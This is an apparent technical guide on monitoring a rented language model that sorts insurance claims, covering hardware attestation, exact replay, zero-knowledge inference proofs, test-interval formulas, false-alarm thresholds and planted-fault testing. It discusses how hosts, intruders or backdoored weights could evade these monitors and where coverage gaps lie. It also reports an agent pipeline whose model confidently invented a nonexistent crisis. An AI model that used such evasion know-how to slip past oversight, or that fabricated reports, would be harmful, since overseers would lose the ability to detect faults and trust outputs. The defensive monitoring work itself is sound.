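Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language model service this way:

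1. An Intel or AMD processor starts a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's equivalent feature extends the protection to the graphics chip.
2. The processor computes a *measurement*, a hash of the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up command. The start-up files include a program that verifies the disk, so the measurement also covers the software stored there.
3. The program that runs the model checks the hash of the weights and creates a key for encrypted connections.
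4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that its own connection uses the program's key.

The last check prevents the host from showing a valid report while sending the customer's requests to another machine. Because this check covers the whole connection, the insurer doesn't need to sample individual claims.

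The measurement is a long number. To find out what it represents, someone has to read the program's source code and work out what measurement it should produce. The program therefore has to be public, although the weights can stay secret. For an open-weight model, the insurer can download the weights from the developer and compute their expected hash. For a closed model, it can check only whether the same name always refers to the same file, which would still reveal a retrained model under an old name, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

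Legitimate software updates also change the measurement, so the insurer has to review each update or appoint someone to do it. If staff accept every new value, the host could switch to a program that loads another model.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3-8B, a small model, on one NVIDIA H100 chip:

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
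| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

A busy host would care most about the last row, because the host charges by the token. The insurer wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. A larger model spread over several chips could have a different overhead, so the insurer should ask its host for figures on the model it rents.

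Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation also ties the service to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The protection can fail through stolen signing keys, faulty firmware or side channels, which are indirect traces of a chip's activity, such as timing. The host has physical access to the machines, so it has more opportunity than most attackers to exploit a weakness. The insurer should ask which known weaknesses affect the host's chips and whether the host has installed the fixes.

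Some providers use this kind of hardware for other purposes. Anthropic describes its Confidential Inference tools as a way to protect model weights from theft and to show that customers' data stays private. To learn which model answered, customers would need a report they could check themselves.

### Replay on a trusted copy

Because the insurer's model has public weights, the insurer can rerun the request on its own copy and compare the answers. To do this, it needs the full prompt, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). It has to trust only its own copy and machine. The main expense is a computer that can hold the model, which the insurer also needs for the substitution tests.

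The same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, which makes verification difficult. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that outputs can differ with the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together.

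These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

One remedy is to make the host's arithmetic repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted methods for this. Its own method generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a consistent order, and rolls back whenever the two results differ. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation* makes the results of a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, identical on three generations of NVIDIA chips. *EigenAI* (2026) uses repeatable arithmetic in a service where other parties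 rerun a disputed request and compare the results bit by bit.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) imitates the host's arithmetic in software without changing it, so an auditor can reproduce the exact rounding of several NVIDIA chips without owning them. The rounding errors are evidence of which hardware and software the host used. This works only if the host supplies enough detail about how it ran the request and its software avoids certain operations whose order varies from run to run.

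Other methods accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets an allowed error for each operation in the model. *DiFR* (2025) compares the host's tokens with those from a trusted run that uses the same random seed. A tolerance wide enough for every honest host may also let through a copy with slightly rounded weights, so before relying on a check, the insurer should try it on such a copy.

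Replay can check the weights, precision and sampling settings. It can also expose a hidden prompt or filter that changed the host's answer, because the insurer's copy will give a different one. Customers of closed models can't do the replay themselves because they have neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt. They need someone with access to do it for them, or a proof they can check without the weights.

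### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. After answering a request, it writes the model's calculation as a set of equations and produces a proof that it knows intermediate values that satisfy every equation. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

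A customer can check the provider's calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of long sums, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common way to check them, called *sumcheck*. The provider claims a total, then answers a random challenge in each round, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total has almost no chance of passing them all.

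Producing the proof is the expensive part. These are some of the largest published results:

| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics chip | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 2.6 tokens per second | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |
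| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 135 MiB |

The zkLLM and Attestable figures come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that such results aren't directly comparable because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. Attestable's figures originally come from a company blog post. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the company hasn't published its code and that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's average speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

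FlashProve is a research prototype from Anthropic and several partners. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. Checking one proof took 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed.

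*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times and a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving all 2,000 of the insurer's daily claims would cost $128, and proving 29 of them would cost less than $2. Handling the proofs would be harder than paying for them, because 2,000 proofs would occupy about 263 GiB and take one processor core more than ten hours to check. A random sample therefore makes more sense.

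A customer who holds the weights may not need a proof, because they can check an answer by repeating the calculation. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, while repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds. Proofs are most useful when the weights are secret or the customer can't run the model.

### What the proofs cover

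FlashProve's default proof covers only the most probable next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That might suit a sorter that answers with a single word, but the insurer's claims take about 1,000 tokens each and would barely fit. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that it accepts a reply the provider cut short as if it were just a shorter reply. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the stopping rule.

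Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none of the replies matched that model's top choice at every token. An honest provider that served the ordinary version could therefore fail the exact check.

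The whole-number version can also be less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals. The insurer would have to repeat its own tests and write a new reference state before switching to such a version.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. This rules them out for closed models but doesn't matter for the insurer's model. If a model's weights are open, anyone can also recompute its Sable commitment from the published file. With a closed model, the customer has to trust the provider's claim about which model the commitment represents, unless an outside evaluator has tested a model under the same commitment.

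Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation, with an allowance for rounding. The method also covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every reply and still pass. To lower that limit to a tenth, the provider would have to prove 2,073 samples instead of 315. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, so the method is far from ready for the insurer.

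*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that is faster than a full proof but gives less certainty. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one path through the network. The check would miss a change that didn't affect the revealed values. On a 7-billion-weight model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof.

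Proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but customers still rely on cryptographic assumptions and on the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security.

### What a valid result leaves open

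Each method shows at most that the approved model and settings produced an answer. If the garages start billing for repairs they never make, the approved sorter will pay their invoices and every check will pass. The checks will also pass if the developer's published weights contained a backdoor or the insurer's approved software contained a bug. None of the methods detects changes outside the calculation it measures or repeats.

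| Layer | Content hash | Attestation | Replay | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if the host is honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Only if the host is honest and the hash covers it | Yes | If the effect exceeds the tolerance | Yes, usually for a whole-number version |
| Host's prompt and filters | Only if the host is honest and the hash covers them | If they run inside the measured machine | If they change a sampled answer | If they change a proved answer |
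| Router | No | If the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the measured machine | For sampled requests | For proved requests |
| Retrieved documents, tools and user interface | No | Only parts inside the measured machine | No | No |

For example, if the insurer's document index supplies last year's policy wording, that wording becomes part of the prompt. The host can then prove that the right model produced the correct output for that prompt, even though the policy wording in it is out of date.

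### What services offered at the end of 2026

Of the companies in *Silent Updates*, only Replicate offered content hashes, and no developer let outsiders verify which model was in use. Cai and colleagues name two main barriers to attestation: it depends on particular hardware and software, and providers must be willing to offer it.

Attestable, which offers proofs, launched in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company called its figures alpha results and limited inputs to 16,000 tokens. Anthropic released FlashProve's code, but Ticong notes that Anthropic describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services.

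Replay is the most practical choice for the insurer because the insurer already has access to the weights. The insurer can ask the host to turn on repeatable arithmetic and disclose its chip type, software version and settings. If the insurer then rents the same type of chip and an honest request gives the same answer on both machines, it can begin replaying 29 random claims a day.

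## Choosing monitors and deciding how often to run them

The insurer now has more possible monitors than its staff could run and read. For each row of the threat model, it should choose the cheapest monitor whose signal differs when that failure occurs and is outside the control of whoever causes the failure.

### The selection rule

In the substitution row, the host secretly runs a smaller model, which costs the insurer €8,000 a day. Recording the model name in each reply is free, but the host writes that name and, if dishonest, would leave it unchanged. The population stability index costs almost as little and uses customers' claims, which the host can't alter, but those claims look the same whichever model sorts them. Hand checks would work because the smaller model makes more mistakes and the host can't influence which claims staff pick. However, they would take about 52 days, by which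 time the fault would have cost €416,000. Replaying claims on the insurer's own copy of the model costs more to run but could reveal the swap within days.

A comparison of monitors and schedules has to include the harm done before a failure is detected and the staff time spent on false alarms, as well as the price of the tests.

The rule works only for failures that someone has listed. The insurer should keep hand-checking a random sample of claims, even if another monitor is cheaper for each listed failure, because a rise in errors will eventually show up in the sample whatever its cause.

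Bajaj pairs each of six classes of failure with suggested monitors, such as the age of retrieved documents for faults in the links between a model and the rest of its system. These suggestions are a good source of candidates, but they don't cover who controls each signal, so the insurer has to add that.

### What each monitor can detect

The table compares six kinds of monitor. Identity tests compare the host's answers with those of the published weights. Verified computation covers attestation, replay and cryptographic proofs. Independent logs record changes and are kept where the people who make the changes can't edit them.

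| Monitor | Drift | Hidden policy change | Substitution | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Yes, if the mix of claims changes. **Blind** if only the right answers change | **Blind** | **Blind** | **Blind** |
| Hand-labelled samples | Yes, after weeks | Yes, after weeks | After weeks. **Blind** in practice if the host swaps few requests | A few of the false payments, after weeks |
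| Fixed probes | **Blind** | Yes, for subjects the probes cover | Weak, and the host may recognise them | **Blind** without the trigger |
| Identity tests | **Blind** | Sometimes, for example a hidden prompt | Yes, except for very similar models | **Blind** without the trigger |
| Verified computation | **Blind** | Yes, for the parts it covers | Yes | Attestation, yes. Replay, if a replayed claim contains the trigger. **Blind** if the published weights were already altered |
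| Independent logs | **Blind** | Yes, if they record prompts and filters | **Blind** if the host writes them | Yes, if the intruder can't edit them |

Some cells depend on details the table leaves out. For example, Solozobov classifies a change in how common each correct answer is as only partly observable without labels, so input statistics may or may not reveal a general rise in fraud.

The host's log of who replaced which file is useful evidence if an intruder altered the weights, because the host is a victim too. The same log may be worthless to the insurer if the host itself swapped the model, because the host could have falsified it.

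Hand-labelled samples and verified computation together cover at least part of every column, but hand checks are slow. The insurer adds fixed probes because a hidden policy change costs €12,000 a day and probes can reveal it on the first day.

### Hidden faults in machinery

Engineers have long had to decide how often to test equipment that can fail unnoticed. An emergency shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody will know until someone needs to close it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers such faults with *proof tests*, regular checks that the equipment still works.

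Airlines developed a related method called reliability-centred maintenance. Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978) gave the first full account of it. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, uses the method for aircraft, and its manual defines a *failure-finding task* as a scheduled check for a hidden failure that has already happened.

If a hidden failure could endanger people, the manual requires crews to test often enough to reduce the risk to an agreed level. If it would only cost money, the test has to be worth its cost. The insurer can mostly use the cost standard, but a system that helped decide medical treatment would need the safety standard.

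If no test is good enough, NAVAIR tells engineers to redesign the item or restrict its use. The insurer's €10,000 cap on immediate payments is already a restriction of this kind.

Some failures give warning before they do harm. For these, a later edition of the manual, reposted as NAVAIR (2026), sets the inspection interval by dividing the time from the first detectable sign to the failure by the number of inspections wanted in that period. For example, if battery prices usually rise for 60 days before the sorter's errors on electric cars exceed the accepted rate, an analyst who wants three chances to notice the rise should check prices every 20 days.

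### How often to test

For example, the nightly update to the insurer's index of policy wordings sometimes fails without an error message, and the sorter goes on using old wordings. Suppose this happens once every 60 days on average and costs €1,500 for each day it lasts. An analyst can detect it by comparing retrieved wordings with the current editions, which takes half a day and costs €200.

Let faults begin at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and let a perfect test run every $T$ days. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it waits $T/2$ days for the next one. If faults are rare compared with tests, the share of time the system spends in a failed state is about

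$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\lambda = 1/60$ and a test every four days, the index is out of date about 3.3% of the time.

An operator that knows what share it will tolerate can use the formula to work out how often to check. Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)* gives the usual version, in which the interval is twice the mean time between failures multiplied by the acceptable share. To keep the index out of date no more than 2% of the time, the analyst would have to check it every $2 \times 60 \times 0.02 = 2.4$ days. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, process plants have to do a calculation of this kind, because their industry's standard, IEC 61511, requires them to base the frequency of proof tests on the calculated probability of failure.

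A stuck valve does no harm until an emergency, so plant engineers care about the chance of finding it stuck on that day. The sorter handles 2,000 claims a day, and a fault starts costing money at once. It therefore makes more sense for the insurer to minimise cost than to choose an acceptable share. If each test costs $C$ and a fault does harm $h$ a day, the average daily cost is

$$K(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}.$$

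Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, $-C/T^2 + \lambda h/2$, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}.$$

For the index, $T^* = \sqrt{400/25} = 4$ days. The insurer then spends €50 a day on tests and loses €50 a day to undetected faults.

Most tests are imperfect. If each one independently detects the fault with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ tests on average, so the mean delay is

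$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a test has a power of 0.69, which *API-TAIL* matched or exceeded in most of its settings, running it every four days detects a failure after 3.8 days on average instead of two. The cheapest interval falls to 2.9 days, but switching to it would save only about €7 a day.

The insurer will rarely know $\lambda$ with any confidence, but the best interval depends only on its square root, so errors in the estimate matter less. If the index actually fails every 15 days, the best interval is two days, and an insurer that tests every four days pays 25% more than it needs to.

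The formula also shows when a test isn't worth running. At the cheapest interval, the total cost is $\lambda h T^*$ a day. If the insurer ran no tests and each fault was noticed after $D$ days, the cost would be $\lambda h D$ a day. A perfect test is therefore worth running only if the fault would otherwise last longer than $T^*$. If customers always complained about old wordings within three days, the insurer could cancel the analyst's checks.

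### When the formulas fail

Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test must match the conditions of a real emergency and reveal every hidden fault without causing new ones, and that repairs must leave the equipment as good as new. The standard's formula for a common arrangement of two safety devices assumes that tests reveal every fault, an assumption that Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic for many applications".

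Rausand and Lundteigen also point out that "coverage" can mean either the chance that a test detects any given fault or the fraction of faults that the test can detect at all. Confusing the two could badly mislead the insurer.

Suppose the analyst compares only motor policies, and 69% of update failures affect those. The other 31% affect home policies, which staff review once a year. The test now has a power of 1 for some faults and zero for the rest. With a test every $T$ days and a full review every $\tilde{T}$ days, the mean delay is

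$$0.69 \times \frac{T}{2} + 0.31 \times \frac{\tilde{T}}{2} = 0.69 \times 2 + 0.31 \times 182.5 \approx 58 \text{ days}.$$

The average power is 0.69 in both examples, but the mean delay is 58 days in this example and 3.8 days in the other. If the analyst checked motor policies every hour, the mean delay would still be about 57 days.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator HSE, illustrates the same limit with a shutdown valve. The valve develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year, and the plant tests it fully every four years, so the average chance of finding it failed is $0.016 \times 4/2 = 0.032$. Adding a partial test, which moves the valve part of the way every three months, reveals faults that account for 0.009 of that yearly rate and cuts the chance to 0.015. Repeating the partial test more often can't bring the chance below 0.014, because only the full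 test reveals the remaining faults.

This problem occurs in tests of AI models too. The test in *API-TAIL* never detected one older release from the developer's own platform, so running it every hour would not help against a host that used that release in the same way.

Even a test that can detect a fault may miss it repeatedly for the same reason. If the insurer's injury probes contain few words that a new filter reacts to, a test that misses the fault today is more likely to miss it again tomorrow. Suppose a test run every four days has a power of 0.9 for half of all faults and 0.1 for the other half. The mean detection delay is about 20 days, because the hard faults take 38 days on average. Calculating the delay from the test's average power of 0.5 would give only six days.

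The insurer should therefore estimate power separately for each variant of a fault. NAVAIR similarly warns analysts about combining failure modes that differ in how likely a check is to detect them. The insurer can also replace some probes at each run, so that an unlucky choice of probes doesn't persist for months.

### False alarms across many monitors

Each new monitor adds false alarms as well as coverage. Suppose the 200 daily probes cover ten types of claim, with 20 probes for each, and the insurer raises an alarm when at least four answers of one type are wrong. Each type then has a 1.6% chance of a false alarm each day, which adds up to about 58 false alarms a year across all ten types. With that many, staff would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

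Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe the standard way to set such thresholds jointly. The operator chooses an acceptable probability $\alpha$ that any of its $K$ monitors raises a false alarm, then allows each monitor

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

If two monitors share a total false-alarm probability of 1%, each gets 0.5%. This equal split, called the Bonferroni correction, works whether or not the monitors are independent. If they are independent, the Šidák correction allows each monitor slightly more, $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$, where $\alpha$ is the total and $K$ is the number of monitors. For ten monitors and a total of 5%, it allows 0.51% each instead of 0.50%, so the choice of correction hardly matters.

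Monitors that tend to go off together have a lower joint false-alarm rate than independent ones, because their false alarms fall on fewer days. Marín and Chaudhary mistakenly write that the rate can be higher. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it on a live system, but the Bonferroni guarantee doesn't depend on such a test.

If the insurer accepts a total false-alarm rate of 5% per run, it can allow each type of claim 0.5%. An alarm threshold of four wrong answers exceeds that limit. A threshold of five has a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per type and reduces false alarms from 58 a year to about nine. It also lowers the power to detect the tightened filter from 96% to 88% and increases the mean detection delay by about two hours, which costs roughly €1,000 per fault. If each false alarm takes €1,000 of staff time to investigate, the higher threshold saves about €49,000 a year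 in investigations.

The same correction has a larger effect on the hand checks. Testing 20 types of claim with a joint rate of 5% leaves 0.25% for each. The number of electric-car claims needed rises from 15 to about 28, which takes ten days to collect at three a day. The insurer can get back to five days by checking three more electric-car claims a day.

The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to the total. The insurer should give a larger share to monitors for which a strict threshold would cause an expensive delay. It should also add up the expected false alarms over a year, since a joint rate that looks small for one run can produce many false alarms over 365 runs.

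### Failure budgets

Bajaj's failure budget addresses a different decision, namely how many known failures an operator will accept before it has to act. Each failure $e$ gets a weight $w_e$ of 3 if it is critical, 2 if high, 1 if medium and 0.5 if low. If the system has handled $N$ requests and its budget is $B$ weighted failures per 1,000 requests, the share of the budget used is

$$U = \frac{\sum_e w_e}{N/1000} \times \frac{100\%}{B}.$$

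Bajaj sets limits of 1 for critical decisions, 5 for customer-facing systems, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Using less than 50% of this budget counts as healthy, 50% to 80% as elevated, 80% to 100% as a warning, and more than 100% as a breach.

In Bajaj's credit example, one critical failure and one high one give a weighted total of 5 in 100,000 requests. This uses 5% of the budget of 1 per 1,000 requests, not 50% as printed. The system is therefore healthy, although Bajaj lists its status as "warning". Even 50% would only be "elevated" under Bajaj's own bands. The example's chatbot has a weighted total of 4 in 500,000 requests against a budget of 5 per 1,000, which is 0.16%, as printed.

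The budget would need changing to suit the insurer, which accepted an error rate of 5%, or 50 per 1,000. At that rate, the insurer would breach the customer-facing limit on the first day even if it counted every error as low. It could instead count only errors above the accepted rate and set its own limit for those.

The excess error rate has to be calculated from the number of claims checked. If staff find eight errors in 100 checked claims when five would be expected, the excess is three per 100, or 30 per 1,000. Dividing the same three errors by all 2,000 claims that day would give 1.5 per 1,000, which treats all the unchecked claims as correct.

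### The insurer's finished design

To set the intervals, the insurer has to guess how often each fault occurs. Suppose it expects a hidden policy change as large as the one in the threat model every 180 days, a substitution every two years and an intrusion every ten years.

Each run of the probes costs about €0.20 in fees and €26 in expected false alarms. For the policy change, that gives an interval of about 0.9 days between runs, so the insurer runs the probes every morning.

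For substitution and tampering, it rents a machine that can hold the model and replays recent claims on its own copy of the published weights. A session costs €40, including staff time. Because one session serves both rows, the insurer adds their expected harm:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 40}{8{,}000/730 + 15{,}000/3{,}650}} \approx 2.3 \text{ days}.$$

The insurer runs a session every other day. Each session includes 29 random claims, and the insurer checks that its copy gives exactly the same answer as the host for each one. If the host won't support exact replay, the insurer can run an identity test instead.

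The session also covers every immediate payment above €2,500, perhaps 100 a day. For these, the insurer compares only which pile each copy assigns the claim to, so small differences in arithmetic seldom matter. If two unaltered copies disagree on one claim in 100, staff read about two disagreements per session. The intruder's five false claims a day would add about ten more, and anyone who read them together might notice the phrase they share. This comparison meets the selection rule because the intruder altered the host's copy but not the insurer's.

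For drift, the insurer relies on hand checks and has its assessors visit the sampled claims first, which cuts the wait for outcomes from 30 days to 10. Its earlier estimate of 21 days for the garage fraud assumed that the fraud began on the first day of a batch and that the test caught it at the first attempt, but on average a fault begins halfway through a batch. If a test with power $p$ needs a full batch of $T$ days and the results take $L$ days, the mean delay is about $T(1/p + 1/2) + L$. With 11-day batches, a power of 80% and a 10-day wait for results, that is 29 days.

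| Failure | Monitor and interval | Mean delay | Harm per fault | Action after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: battery prices | Hand checks of electric-car claims, in five-day batches | 19 days | €91,000 | Handlers take all 60 electric-car claims a day until the insurer has retested the sorter |
| Drift: garage fraud | 100 random hand checks a day, in 11-day batches | 29 days | €350,000 | Investigators look for what the wrong claims share, and handlers take claims of that kind |
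| Hidden policy change | 200 probes every morning | 0.6 days | €7,600 | Handlers take the affected type of claim while the host explains what changed |
| Substitution | Exact replay of 29 random claims, every other day | 1 day | €8,000 | The insurer saves the answers, tests a second batch and moves claims to another host if the result holds |
| Tampering | Replay of large immediate payments, every other day | 1 day | €15,000 | Staff hold large payments, and the host checks the hash and access log |

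The fallback actions are narrow on purpose. If every alarm stopped the sorter, handlers would face 2,000 claims a day, and managers would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms. An alarm about injury claims sends handlers about 200 extra claims a day, which a team can plan for.

Bajaj's budget omits silent failures, but the insurer can estimate their effect from the table. If garage fraud occurs once a year and adds 60 wrong claims a day for 29 days, it causes about 2.4 wrong claims per 1,000 over the year. The hidden policy change causes about 0.1 per 1,000. The insurer would therefore gain much more from getting outcomes sooner than from running its probes more often.

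The design still doesn't cover a backdoor in the published weights, a filter on a subject that the probes don't test, or mistakes that both the sorter and the hand checkers make. An intruder who kept false claims below €2,500 would mostly escape the replays, which is a reason to keep that limit secret and vary it. A fault that lasts a few hours may begin and end between two runs of the probes. The insurer should record these gaps in the threat model and name the manager who accepted them.

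An insurer that can replay its claims may also consider running the sorter itself instead of renting the model. This would remove substitution from the threat model, but the insurer would then have to guard the weights against intruders and pay for a machine that is always available.

### An internal search tool

Suppose the insurer's staff also use a language model to search the company's internal documents. They ask 500 questions a day. A typical fault makes an extra 5% of the answers wrong, and each wrong answer wastes €2 of someone's time, so the fault costs €50 a day.

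If such a fault occurs every 60 days, a €200 test is worth running only every 22 days. Staff would probably complain within two weeks, in which case the test isn't worth running at all. An automated test that costs €2 is cheapest overall when run every 2.2 days. The insurer could write 50 questions whose answers are in known documents, run them every other day, and record the model name and the date of the last index update. After an alarm, it can put a notice on the search page and direct staff to ordinary keyword search.

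Hand-labelled samples and replay would be excessive here. If a swapped model cost €20 a day, it would cost €7,300 over a year, which may be less than the cost of the staff time needed to set up replay.

These savings depend on how staff use the answers. If claims handlers start looking up policy wordings in the tool before deciding claims, a wrong answer may cost €200, as much as a missorted claim. The same fault then costs €5,000 a day, so the €200 test, which wasn't worth running before, is worth running every 2.2 days.

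## Testing the monitors with planted faults

Suppose the insurer's morning probes have raised no alarm for six months. The sorter may have worked properly all that time, or the probes may have stopped working. At the threshold the insurer chose, working probes should raise about nine false alarms a year. If the days are independent, they would go six months without one only about 1% of the time, so the lack of alarms suggests that the probes have stopped working. It wouldn't suggest this for a monitor that hardly ever raises false alarms.

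Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) explains how an alert can stop working unnoticed. Cloudflare's monitoring program searches stored measurements at regular intervals and raises an alert if it finds a match. If an engineer misspells a measurement's name, or an upgrade renames it, the search finds nothing and returns no error, just as it would if nothing were wrong. Tests on made-up data can still pass because that data uses the old name. Cloudflare therefore wrote a tool that runs every alert's search on live data and reports any missing measurements.

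Another precaution is an alert that is always on. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes an outside service that receives this alert every few minutes and notifies staff if it stops arriving. This reveals a broken path between the monitor and the staff, but the operator has to plant a fault to find out whether the monitor would detect one.

### Eight weeks of one agent system

Wu runs a personal assistant, built on language models, that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. By the end of that period, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which verify that system-wide rules still hold.

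The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved its notes in a file that also happened to control its replies. It answered every message with a code that another program deleted, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access to scheduled jobs. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

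In another incident, a nightly job collected material from about 290 notes and used a language model to find themes in it. One malformed character cut a request short, and a server returned an error. The job wrote errors to the same channel as its results, so the next program saved them as material from the notes. The language model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent out as a routine digest. The most important repair was to add a single redirection symbol that sent error messages to a separate channel.

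The governance checks also had a silent failure. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of these checks and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check and seeing that the check still passed.

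A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu also examined 15 incidents and found that the governance checks that existed before each one could have prevented none of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. The checks that Wu added afterwards would prevent a recurrence of 13 of the 15 (87%).

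The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. Wu included a failure only if every automatic indicator had stayed green, which excluded anything the checks had caught in time. The 87% is more informative, but it is a retrospective judgement by the people who wrote the new checks, and it counts some partial blocks as successes.

The study covers one system with one human operator, who may have been unusually attentive. Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper, and no independent person classified the failures. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silences may exceed 60 days. The percentages therefore don't apply to the insurer, but the 67 empty checks are reason enough for it to test its own monitors.

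### How to plant a fault

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a row of the threat model. Write down the size of the fault, what will count as detection and how soon it should happen. Doing this first prevents the planner from counting a vague remark as a success later.
2. Introduce the fault in a copy of the system or a small slice of traffic, and confirm that it has an effect.
3. Keep it from the people on duty. Only the planner and one manager with the authority to stop the test should know.
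4. Record when the fault began, when the monitor flagged it and when someone who could act on it knew.
5. Remove the fault, confirm that the system matches its reference state again, and tell the staff.

The check in step 2 matters because some planted faults do nothing. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) planted faults in OpenStack, a widely used program for running cloud services, and six faults in one of its components stayed dormant. An operator who didn't know that a fault was dormant would wrongly blame the monitor for missing it.

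For the insurer, testing on a copy is usually better than testing on a slice of live traffic. One percent of its traffic is 20 claims a day, so a three-point rise in the error rate would add fewer than one wrong claim a day. That is far too few for the hand checks to detect, but even one could send an honest customer to the fraud team.

### Three faults the insurer can plant safely

To test its drift monitor, the insurer can alter the results that the monitor uses, since it can't make garages cheat. The planner copies the latest batch of 1,100 hand checks and changes 33 results from correct to wrong, which raises the error rate by three percentage points, as the garage fraud would. The planner also puts the name of an invented garage chain on those 33 claims so that no real garage comes under suspicion. The analyst receives the copy, while the planner reads the original in case it contains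 a real fault. This tests the calculation and the analyst, but not whether assessors would notice missing repairs when they inspect a car.

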